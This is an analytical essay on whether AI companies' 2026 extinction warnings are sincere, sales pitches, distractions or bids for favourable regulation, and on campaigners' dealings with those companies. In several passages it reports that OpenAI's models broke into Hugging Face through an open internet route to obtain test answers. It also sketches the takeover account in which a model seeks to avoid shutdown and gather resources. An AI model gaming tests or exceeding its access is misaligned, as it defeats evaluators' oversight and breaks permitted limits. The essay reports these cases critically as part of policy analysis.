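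Bode adds that the warnings help companies exaggerate what their software can do, prepare the way for protectionist laws and put some distance between executives and their bad decisions. Critics often run together four claims that need separate tests:

- The warnings are false.
- They advertise the product's power.
- They draw attention away from present harms.
- They invite rules that protect established companies.

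A true warning could still help to sell software, and a false one might distract nobody.

### Are the warnings false?

In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) calls the prediction of mass extinction "completely unsubstantiated", but accepts that criminals could use AI to develop biological weapons or bring down a power grid. Ball complains that nobody asked Evan Hubinger how he arrived at his estimate of more than 10%, which "seems plucked out of thin air". The complaint is fair, but an estimate with no calculation behind it could be too low as well as too high.

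Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, gives a reason to think the danger is imaginary. Seymour argues that a language model is a fixed mathematical function and has no more goals than a thermostat. Researchers talk as if it had goals because this helps them predict what it will do. In the standard account of an AI takeover, a model with the wrong goal acquires others, such as avoiding being switched off and gathering resources. Seymour thinks this account treats goals as a real cause of the model's behavior, when they are only a useful way to describe it.

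Models can be harmful even if Seymour is right that they want nothing. A chess program wants nothing, but its opponent should still expect it to defend its king. The takeover account requires only that a model keep acting as if it had a goal, including in ways that nobody asked for. OpenAI's models did this in July when they broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, though that is far less serious than killing everyone.

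The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, blames OpenAI for the break-in. The company had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet and could have shut the models down if they had been paying attention. This helps to explain why the break-in succeeded, but not why the models attempted it. People who fear extinction could accept Mitchell's whole account, because they also fear inattentive developers.

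The fear is also common outside the companies. Alexander cites a 2024 survey, by Grace and colleagues, of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics and had no AI model to sell. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more, though these are opinions about the future and could all be wrong.

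### Do they advertise the product?

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) applies the idea to companies preparing to sell shares to the public. Serazio argues that investors who pay a trillion dollars for a company want to own the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. Jacob Coxon had written that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio replies that a warning can be real and still work as advertising, "intentional or not".

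The motive and the effect need different evidence. To judge the motive, we can ask how much more likely a person would be to do something if they were sincere than if they were selling:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the act if sincere ÷ chance of the act if selling)

Suppose a chief executive warns of extinction shortly before a stock market listing. If sincere and cynical executives are equally likely to do that, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the warning should not change our estimate of whether the executive is sincere. Now suppose an employee gives up valuable shares to speak. If sincere people are ten times as likely to do this as cynical people, even odds become ten to one in favour of sincerity.

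Alexander gives examples of people who risked or gave up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. Bode objects that Coxon had already made a small fortune, which would have made resigning easier. But someone using warnings to sell AI would have had no reason to resign. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before giving his warnings, and Yoshua Bengio wasn't affiliated with a major AI company. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

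People who leave AI companies can have other interests, such as selling books or attracting donations to a new charity. These might tempt them to exaggerate the danger, but not to promote their former employer's chatbot.

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, probably did not invent the fear of superintelligence to raise money. Alexander found a record of him discussing the risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said in a podcast interview that he hoped companies could be made to cooperate on safety. These early statements also count against Ball's claim in *Prospect* that the industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. So does Ball's own account, which traces the story to writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book on superintelligence came out in 2014.

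Sincere warnings don't exonerate the companies, however. Seymour, in Jacobin, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but argues that the danger is the industry's excuse for building the technology. The reasoning is that somebody is bound to build it, so conscientious people should do so before bad ones do. A person can honestly believe this and also become very rich by acting on it. OpenAI's founders used the same reasoning about Google's DeepMind in 2015.

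There is much less evidence that the warnings sell anything. AI shares fell amid the alarm in the days before Lennard wrote. Share prices fall for many reasons, but we would expect a successful advertisement to investors to raise them. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs, so the companies mostly promise convenience in their paid advertising. Business customers might still respond to a frightening reputation. A researcher could test this by describing the same product to purchasing managers, with and without its maker's warning, and asking what they would pay.

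Exaggerating AI's power may do damage even if it doesn't help companies sell anything. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that inflated claims have encouraged armies and health services to use AI before it is ready, and that people who don't know the technology well are more likely to accept its mistakes. Extinction warnings might contribute to this, although promises to cure every disease within a decade probably contribute more directly.

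### Do they distract people from present harms?

The claim that extinction warnings distract from AI's present harms was familiar well before 2026. In a 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

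Hoes and Gilardi ran the first experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Participants came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and nobody took part twice. They were randomly assigned to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

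Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these were within ten years and how significant they would be. If extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms, participants who read them should have given those harms lower ratings. The table shows how many points the existential headlines moved the average rating on each scale, with the adjusted P value in brackets.

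| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if none were true, about three would still fall below 0.05 by luck (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). They adjusted the P values upwards to allow for this.

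The existential headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause existential harm, although the effect was less clear when the June participants used a ten-point scale. Five of the six results for immediate harm in the table were increases, but only the one from February was statistically clear. In the sixth, from May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. Its p-value was just above the 0.05 threshold, so it would be wrong to ignore this result.

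The larger June experiment didn't reproduce the drop. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4 on a ten-point scale. The experiments differed in more than size. Half of the May participants were British, and each May participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while the June participants rated them all. Together, the experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people much less alert to present harms.

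However, participants could rate every harm as highly as they liked, whereas a parliament can't give every subject a full day of debate. They also answered soon after reading a few headlines, and these ratings don't measure salience. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that the findings leave open what happens to research funding and regulators' attention.

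Critics would have to show that extinction warnings caused that kind of distraction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the complaint that extinction talk brought hype and investment, which then drew attention away from present harms. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. The paper accepts that warnings can distract if they concern only imaginary future systems and openly play down current harms, or if executives use them to argue for self-regulation.

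News coverage offers limited support for the distraction claim. In the 27-country study described earlier, only about 7% of articles on AI's harms mentioned existential risks, so these risks could have crowded out little other coverage before late 2024. Extinction got far more coverage in September 2026, but most Americans had already turned against data centers by March. If executives planned to distract the public from data centers, they acted about six months too late. This timing doesn't refute Lennard's argument, which requires only that the change of subject was convenient.

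Warnings can also divert blame. Ball complains that news reports described OpenAI's models as having "gone rogue", as if they were a silicon serial killer, and that Amodei spoke of AI agents as if they were a natural phenomenon like a virus. Reporting that the models escaped makes it easier to forget the engineers than reporting that OpenAI left a route to the internet open. Hoes and Gilardi didn't ask whom their participants blamed. But at the end of September, after three weeks of stories about rogue agents, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, compared with 33% who were more concerned about autonomous AI.

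### Do they invite rules that protect established companies?

Rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of obeying them is fixed. A safety audit costing $2 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% at one that earns $10 million. An executive who frightens legislators into requiring such audits might therefore drive out smaller rivals. Alexander, who rejects this theory, calls it the most popular of the cynical explanations.

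In April 2026, OpenAI backed a very lenient Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would shield developers of the most advanced models from lawsuits over catastrophes. The theory predicts that the leading companies will lobby for demanding rules instead. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261. The table also draws on Tolomia (2026), *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, and PPC Land (2026).

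| | SB 3444, backed by OpenAI | SB 3261, backed by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Disasters that kill or badly hurt at least 100 people, or cause property losses of $1 billion or more | Incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people |
| Main effect | No liability unless the company acted intentionally or recklessly | A system for reporting incidents to legislators and the public |
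| Documents to publish | Safety and transparency reports | A safety and child protection plan |
| Harm to children | Not covered | Liability for death, injury or severe emotional distress |

OpenAI's bill would have protected established companies from claims by victims' families, not from competitors. PPC Land described it as a change of approach for OpenAI, which had previously concentrated on resisting restrictive bills. Experts told Fortune that the bill was unlikely to pass.

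In September, OpenAI's lobbying still differed from its public statements. Just after it joined the call to slow down, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described it as the strongest supporter of negotiations in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical of those talks, saying they risked letting the industry regulate itself. Experts quoted in an Associated Press report, published by PBS News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), said both companies appeared to want public favour and the power to set the terms of their own safety rules. For OpenAI at least, this explanation fits the record better than a plan to burden small rivals with paperwork.

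Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. The bill it backed in Illinois would have made it liable for harm to children, which could have cost it money. But a company that already spends heavily on safety can more easily support safety rules, and may gain if its rivals have to catch up. Warnings of danger can also be used to argue against regulation. If the danger is that a rival develops the technology first, the obvious response is to develop it faster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes companies offering voluntary cooperation in return for regulatory relief, and says Anthropic's leaders have presented AI safety as part of a competition with hostile countries.

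Critics who want strong laws should be careful with the argument that regulation favours incumbents, because people who want hardly any laws use it too. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* objects that red tape favours companies with compliance departments over "scrappy start-ups". It also dismisses extinction as science fiction and says policymakers should worry about civil rights, much as left-wing critics do. It is better to judge each rule by whom it would burden. For example, a safety requirement that applied only to developers of the most powerful models would fall mainly on established companies.

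### Why the view appeals to people who distrust the companies

In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When such a leader warns of extinction, taking the warning seriously seems to require these people to believe someone they distrust. If they see the warning as a sales pitch, they can reject it and stay angry about electricity bills and jobs. They also don't have to accept that the executives are brilliant enough to build something that could end the world.

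However, distrust of AI companies can be a reason to take extinction warnings seriously. People who don't believe a tobacco company's assurances would still believe its private memo admitting that cigarettes cause cancer, because the admission is against its interests. An AI executive's public warning is weaker evidence than a private memo, since the executive chose the audience and the timing. Still, anyone who thinks the companies are careless and greedy has a reason to take the danger more seriously. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported the fear of extinction alongside criticism of corruption in the industry.

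Other critics of the companies treat the two concerns as rivals. Pull The Plug, a British grassroots movement against AI's harms, first published *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, in which Jones (2026) tells readers not to believe the "criti-hype". The news outlet Zeteo published opposing essays by the technology critic Paris Marx and MIRI's Nate Soares. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) doubts that AI will turn on humanity and sees the companies as the greater threat. Ball calls Bernie Sanders "hapless" for trusting the experts who warn of extinction, even though Sanders wants to restrain the same companies Ball criticises.

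Experts are also split. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk. One said the danger lies in people ruling it out as impossible, while another said the most pressing risk at present was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

These critics could still agree on some laws. Mitchell's complaint that OpenAI lacked proper security measures supports requiring companies to secure their test environments, and so does the fear that a more capable model might escape from one. Bode's worry about biological weapons is a reason to test whether models can help make them before release. A ban on superintelligence would be much harder to agree on, because people who think superintelligence is a sales pitch have little reason to spend years campaigning against it.

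## Whether to oppose the companies or work with them

Campaigners have mixed feelings about AI companies, much as the public has about AI. They accuse the companies of gambling with everyone's lives, but they learn much of what they know about the danger from people inside them, and some campaigners accept money from those people. Some treat the companies as opponents, while others think they can achieve more by staying on good terms. Both groups also have to deal with people who want the companies to build quickly and who suspect that proposals for restraint would mostly protect the market leaders.

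### Treating the companies as the source of the danger

Much of this argument has taken place among effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded a large share of the work on AI risk. In *Opinionated take on EA and AI Safety*, posted on the movement's online forum in 2025, a student asked why members weren't "publicly shaming AI researchers every day". The student couldn't see why the movement excused Anthropic, which was openly trying to build AI as capable as people and already had the best coding model, and suspected that many safety advocates didn't want to criticise the company because they hoped to work there. More than 700 people had attended the movement's conference, most of them convinced that AI might kill everyone, but protests in San Francisco drew fewer than 50.

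Another forum member argued that friendliness toward AI companies weakens the warning, because ordinary people on social media are confused when they hear effective altruists say that AI could cause human extinction and then see them take jobs at those companies. This is plausible, because people judge a warning partly by whether the speaker acts on it. However, a listener might also think that someone who works at OpenAI knows what they're talking about, and nobody in the debate offered evidence about which reaction is more common.

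The history of the industry gives opponents a better argument. Scott Alexander disagrees with them, but his 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, is one of the best accounts of that history. It points out that people worried about superintelligence founded the leading companies. Shane Legg had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence before co-founding DeepMind. OpenAI's founders said they wanted to protect humanity, and probably started a race with DeepMind. Safety researchers then left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which raised $580 million, mostly from people who liked its promises about safety. Each new group of founders hoped to be more careful than the last, but also gave the existing companies another rival.

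*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Asked about the movement's mistakes, they commonly cited its support for the leading AI companies, which they said had contributed to a race. But they also complained about advocacy for an "unhelpful pause", so those who regretted cooperation didn't necessarily want confrontation. The sample included nobody from MIRI, the best-known advocate of a halt.

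In politics, opposition to the companies often becomes opposition to the billionaires who own them. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, told fellow Democrats in July 2026 to be "AI populists", according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Casar said consultants were advising candidates to avoid AI for fear of the industry's election spending, and that voters must be clear about which party was on their side against the companies. Alex McCoy of Humans First makes a similar case about concentrated power.

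A campaign that focuses on billionaires needs a clear opponent, and praising one company's safety record would make that opponent less clear. But this focus also suggests remedies such as taxes and fines, which would do little about a model that escapes its developers' control. That could also happen at a publicly owned laboratory.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Yoshua Bengio (2026) asked for a more personal kind of opposition in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter that Transformer published on 8 October. He addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had spent years believing whatever allowed him to continue work he loved, and asked them to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of the companies' effort.

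He granted that there are real reasons to stay, especially since insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. The week before, Bengio had briefed the UN Security Council, where Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave speeches very similar to his. He wrote that they do not act like leaders who believe they have a choice.

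Bengio was also recruiting when he gave his advice. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that it lacks "time, and people like you". The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. That doesn't make his advice wrong, since a researcher who leaves does need somewhere to go.

The harder problem is how departures affect the companies. Suppose one in ten employees would report a fault that their managers preferred to ignore. If Bengio persuades all of them to join LawZero, it gains some excellent staff, but the company loses everyone who would have reported the fault.

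Jacob Coxon's resignation shows how people who leave AI companies and people who stay can help each other. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that others had quit with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger was the most useful of these supporters, and he could not have backed Coxon's post as a current employee if he had resigned a year earlier.

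Joe Benton chose a job between opposing the AI companies and working with them when he moved from Anthropic to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe the companies' systems are. Benton (2026) explained the move in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. He wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the break-in at Hugging Face partly through luck. METR can examine unreleased models only if the companies give it access, so even a group whose purpose is accountability has to keep talking to them.

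### The case for staying on good terms

Alexander argued in 2022 that a campaign of shame would do most damage to "the companies most capable of feeling shame". At the time, he thought these were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders had a change of heart or their employees quit, the lead would pass to companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook. He asked whether we would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook to build it in 2044 or China to build it in 2048.

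The answer depends on how much safer the extra years would make the less careful company. Suppose the careful company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the careless one has a 20% chance, and each year of delay lets researchers cut the careless company's risk by 2 percentage points. Driving out the careful company would make things worse if the delay were four years, because the careless company's risk would still be 12%, but better if the delay were six years, which would cut that risk to 8%. Alexander accepted that his dates were invented and that a delay of thirty years might change the answer.

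Alexander also listed what campaigners would lose by opposing the companies. The companies fund safety teams and give them access to the newest models. Most other AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, but might come to see campaigners the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Friendly companies might also help to write regulations. Alexander compared this with the pharmaceutical industry, where large firms use the rules against small competitors, and called it "company-approved regulatory capture". He said he hated the idea but would accept it if it kept people safe.

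A defender of Anthropic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that nobody can learn to make advanced AI safe without studying advanced models. The writer had become more optimistic after doing technical work on existing systems. The argument is strong if researchers can learn from failures and try again, but it won't persuade people who agree with MIRI that the first serious failure would kill everyone.

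Alexander's argument is out of date in one important respect. Anthropic was a newcomer in 2022, so a campaign could go easy on it and still put pressure on the leading company. By September 2026 Anthropic was winning the race, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). A campaign that goes easy on the most careful company may now be going easy on the leader. Alexander partly expected this, writing that it was "probably only a matter of time" before Anthropic built something terrible. The Center for AI Safety evidently thinks pressure on Anthropic is worthwhile, since its public statement in November was about the risks Anthropic was taking.

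Companies also differ on particular laws, so campaigners have a reason to work with one company on one bill. In July, Transformer reported that Anthropic was backing a Massachusetts bill that would be the first in the country to require outside reviews of models. OpenAI, meanwhile, wanted to harmonise state laws. A campaign group could support the bill alongside Anthropic and still oppose Anthropic's next model.

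### What the employees' letter asked for

The employees' letter of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", is the clearest example of what friendly relations with insiders can produce. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number later reached 1,324. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, lists OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Dario Amodei among the signatories.

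The signatories said every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, so they wanted the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorsed this but stressed that the letter asked for preparation for a possible slowdown, not for a slowdown to begin.

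Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. That probably helped attract signatures, because people who wanted to stop immediately and people who thought they might never need to stop could both sign. Chief executives signed too, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as the complaint of a few unhappy employees. But it also means that most employees risked little by signing, so Coxon's resignation is better evidence of conviction than their signatures.

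Volunteers used the letter straight away. One wrote a template email for Americans to send to their representatives in support of it, and told senders not to worry about whether to ask for a halt or for the means to halt later. A member of the politician's staff would probably just count the sender as one more person who wanted AI regulation. If so, the letter gave campaigners a respectable authority to cite, and its careful wording mattered more to the signatories than to Congress.

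### Why company leaders ask governments to slow them down

The leaders' own explanation is that no company can afford to slow down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem with a standard example from game theory. Suppose that the invented company Halden AI and its only rival must each decide whether to slow down or race, and that each scores the possible results from 0 (worst) to 5 (best):

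| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Halden slows down** | 3 for each | Halden 0, rival 5 |
| **Halden races** | Halden 5, rival 0 | 1 for each |

If the rival slows down, Halden scores 5 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If the rival races, Halden scores 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Halden therefore does better by racing in either case. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and score 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both slowed down. A government could change the result with a penalty of more than 2 points for racing.

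These scores assume that winning the race is wonderful. If Halden's directors really think that a superintelligence built in a hurry might kill them and their children, they might score winning at only 2. They would then prefer to slow down as long as the rival did too, and would race only if they didn't trust the rival to do so. Such companies need a way to check on each other more than they need fines. So the more sincerely the executives fear extinction, the less convincing their claim that only a law could make them slow down, at least if they can inspect one another's work.

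Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had paused some development of advanced models after the Hugging Face break-in. It had also released GPT-6 Astra, which it called a "generational leap", the week before the Axios story.

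Under Amodei's plan that month, each leading company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could verify its promises. Democratic governments and the industry would then govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

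At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline covers risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and powers to slow the most advanced development. Under the limits on self-improvement, a company would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this waiting period the most novel idea in the essay and notes that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

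Amodei still rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are too great and that people can build it safely, though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also defends the company's existence with a theory he calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and some job candidates choose the company for that reason. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice.

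Campaigners can't easily check this account because it depends on recruitment conversations that only the companies know about. Amodei also acknowledges that the method works best for a company in the lead, but that being in the lead speeds up everyone else.

### Replies to the slowdown plans

Karpf, who often dissects essays by technology executives, believes that Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf complains that every part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, because the government would require its rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already follows. He notes that Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

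Karpf's most detailed objection is about the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government makes them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earned $80,000 would sit among people earning five times as much, and Karpf expects that person to apply for a job at Anthropic before long. He thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it approved.

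The November plan addresses part of this, since Amodei now wants a law that requires evaluators at every leading company, but it doesn't settle who should pay them. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October in *An update on independent evaluators*, the company can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. This makes METR more independent than Karpf feared evaluators would be. However, Anthropic granted that independence and could presumably withdraw it, whereas a bank cannot take away its supervisors' independence.

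Conservatives did not welcome Amodei's proposals either. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the magazine *National Review*, Terry (2026) wrote that they had "met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Amodei therefore faces criticism from the left for asking the industry to regulate itself and from the right for asking the government to regulate it.

### The case for building quickly

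David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and ran White House AI policy until March 2026, told Anthropic and OpenAI in September that nothing was stopping them from slowing down. He wrote that the two companies were the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He objected to what the companies wanted in return for slowing down.

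Sacks objected to an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. He told the companies to stop pretending they needed one "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed a government approval system that would replace product liability, the rule that a manufacturer must pay for harm its defective products cause. In his view, liability and the market already discipline AI companies. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the alarm was "becoming a panic". When Amodei published the November plan, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

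Campaigners shouldn't dismiss that charge, because Alexander was reluctantly willing to accept something very close to it. Sacks is also right that a company needs no exemption to slow down by itself. But his advice doesn't account for the prisoner's dilemma, since a company that slowed down alone could lose its customers and staff to its rival. If two companies agreed to slow down, they could face the antitrust problem he tells them to stop worrying about.

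Liability, which he prefers, works best for harm that leaves somebody able to sue. The European Union will soon provide a test for ordinary accidents. From 9 December 2026, it will treat software as a product under strict liability, so victims won't have to prove carelessness.

Others make a moral case for speed. In the forum debate that the student started, Matthew Barnett argued that advanced AI could speed up medicine, and that members of his own family might die if it arrived too late. He also wanted safety, but thought the interests of people alive today make a fairly strong case for building quickly. *Opinionated take on EA and AI Safety* includes the student's reply that if safe AI would bring a million good years, adding 1 percentage point to the risk of extinction would lose 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 of those years on average, while hurrying would gain only about two.

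Another participant objected that the gain could be much larger. If life after advanced AI became twice as good every year, year x would be worth 2ˣ. Starting a year earlier would raise that to 2ˣ⁺¹, doubling the value of every year that followed. The reply was that growth has to stop eventually because the universe contains a limited number of atoms. Once it stops, starting a year earlier adds about one more year instead of doubling the value of each year.

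We can test Barnett's argument on his own terms by counting only people alive now. Roughly 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or about 0.75%. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, which is far more than anyone should expect. Delaying it by a year would then lead to the deaths of 0.75% of living people. The delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI could prevent only a third of the deaths, a reduction of more than 0.25 points would be enough.

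Barnett said his conclusion depends on believing either that the risk is low or that waiting would do little to reduce it. Someone who wants a pause should therefore be able to explain what researchers would do with the extra time.

If rapid building did produce cures, people who favour it could point to them to answer public fear. That might not work, because Americans became more pessimistic about AI between 2025 and 2026 even though they used it much more. But most of them were using it for everyday tasks such as looking things up, and a treatment that saved a relative's life might well impress them more.

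### Racing safely, or not racing at all

People ask the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, whether he wants to speed AI up or slow it down. He thinks this is the wrong choice to argue about, because it treats everyone as simply for or against AI. After the institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, he described two camps among people who worry about AI safety.

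Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think somebody is bound to build superintelligence, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and that it should be their own company or country. Camp B doesn't want anyone to race, because its members expect the result to be uncontrollable or to leave humans powerless or dead.

Tegmark points out that people from both camps signed the 2023 statement on extinction, including Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The 2025 statement divided the camps. Tegmark says he invited the head of every leading American AI company to sign it, and none did. But where someone works doesn't always show which camp they belong to. A person at one of the top companies told him they would have signed if they hadn't feared for their career.

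Tegmark associated Camp A with voluntary promises and Camp B with binding safety standards like those for medicines. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until independent experts have accepted the results of its clinical trials, but this does not ban medicine. Under similar rules, companies could keep developing AI to cure diseases or raise productivity, and could build superintelligence only if they found a way to meet the standards.

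Without Tegmark's distinction, people who want cures from AI but not a race between companies would have to choose between a movement that seems to reject a technology they use and an industry they distrust. The distinction also lets campaigners talk to enthusiasts without attacking their enthusiasm. Alexander and others who favor working with the companies could also accept it if the standards applied to every company at once, because careful developers would then not lose ground to careless ones.

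The two camps have become harder to tell apart since Tegmark described them. Amodei now asks for binding legislation, which used to be a Camp B position. He also says that the "Race to the Top" does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, although he still insists that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

A larger problem is that developers may not be able to separate useful tools from superintelligence. Amodei trained as a biologist and moved to AI because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up medical research. If the best medical researcher turns out to be a very capable general model, a rule against superintelligence might delay some cures, and campaigners would have to say so. If specialised systems can do most of that research, the public can have the cures without a race to superintelligence. Polls can't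 settle which is true, and until scientists do, Tegmark's distinction describes what many people want, but no one can promise that it will hold.

### What company money costs a campaign

In July 2026, it became public that Amodei had given $1 million to Public First, a super PAC that supports AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give it to candidates. Four of Amodei's colleagues gave another $2.15 million in total, according to Transformer. One of them was Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 in protest over safety.

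OpenAI staff gave more than $215,000 to another committee, Guardrails Alliance, which opposes a committee that their company's president, Greg Brockman, helps to fund. Their donations are easier to take as a sign of independence than those of the Anthropic donors, who were spending on the same side as their bosses.

Company money lets a campaign reach people who would never read a newsletter about AI safety. The day after the news about Amodei, a sister organisation announced a project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). But the money also lets critics attack a campaign without arguing about AI. In September, Crozier wrote in the conservative *Washington Examiner* that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warned about AI (Crozier, 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups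 ringing AI alarm bells*). The quotation marks around "independent" do the most to discredit these organisations, and would do so whether or not the warnings were true.

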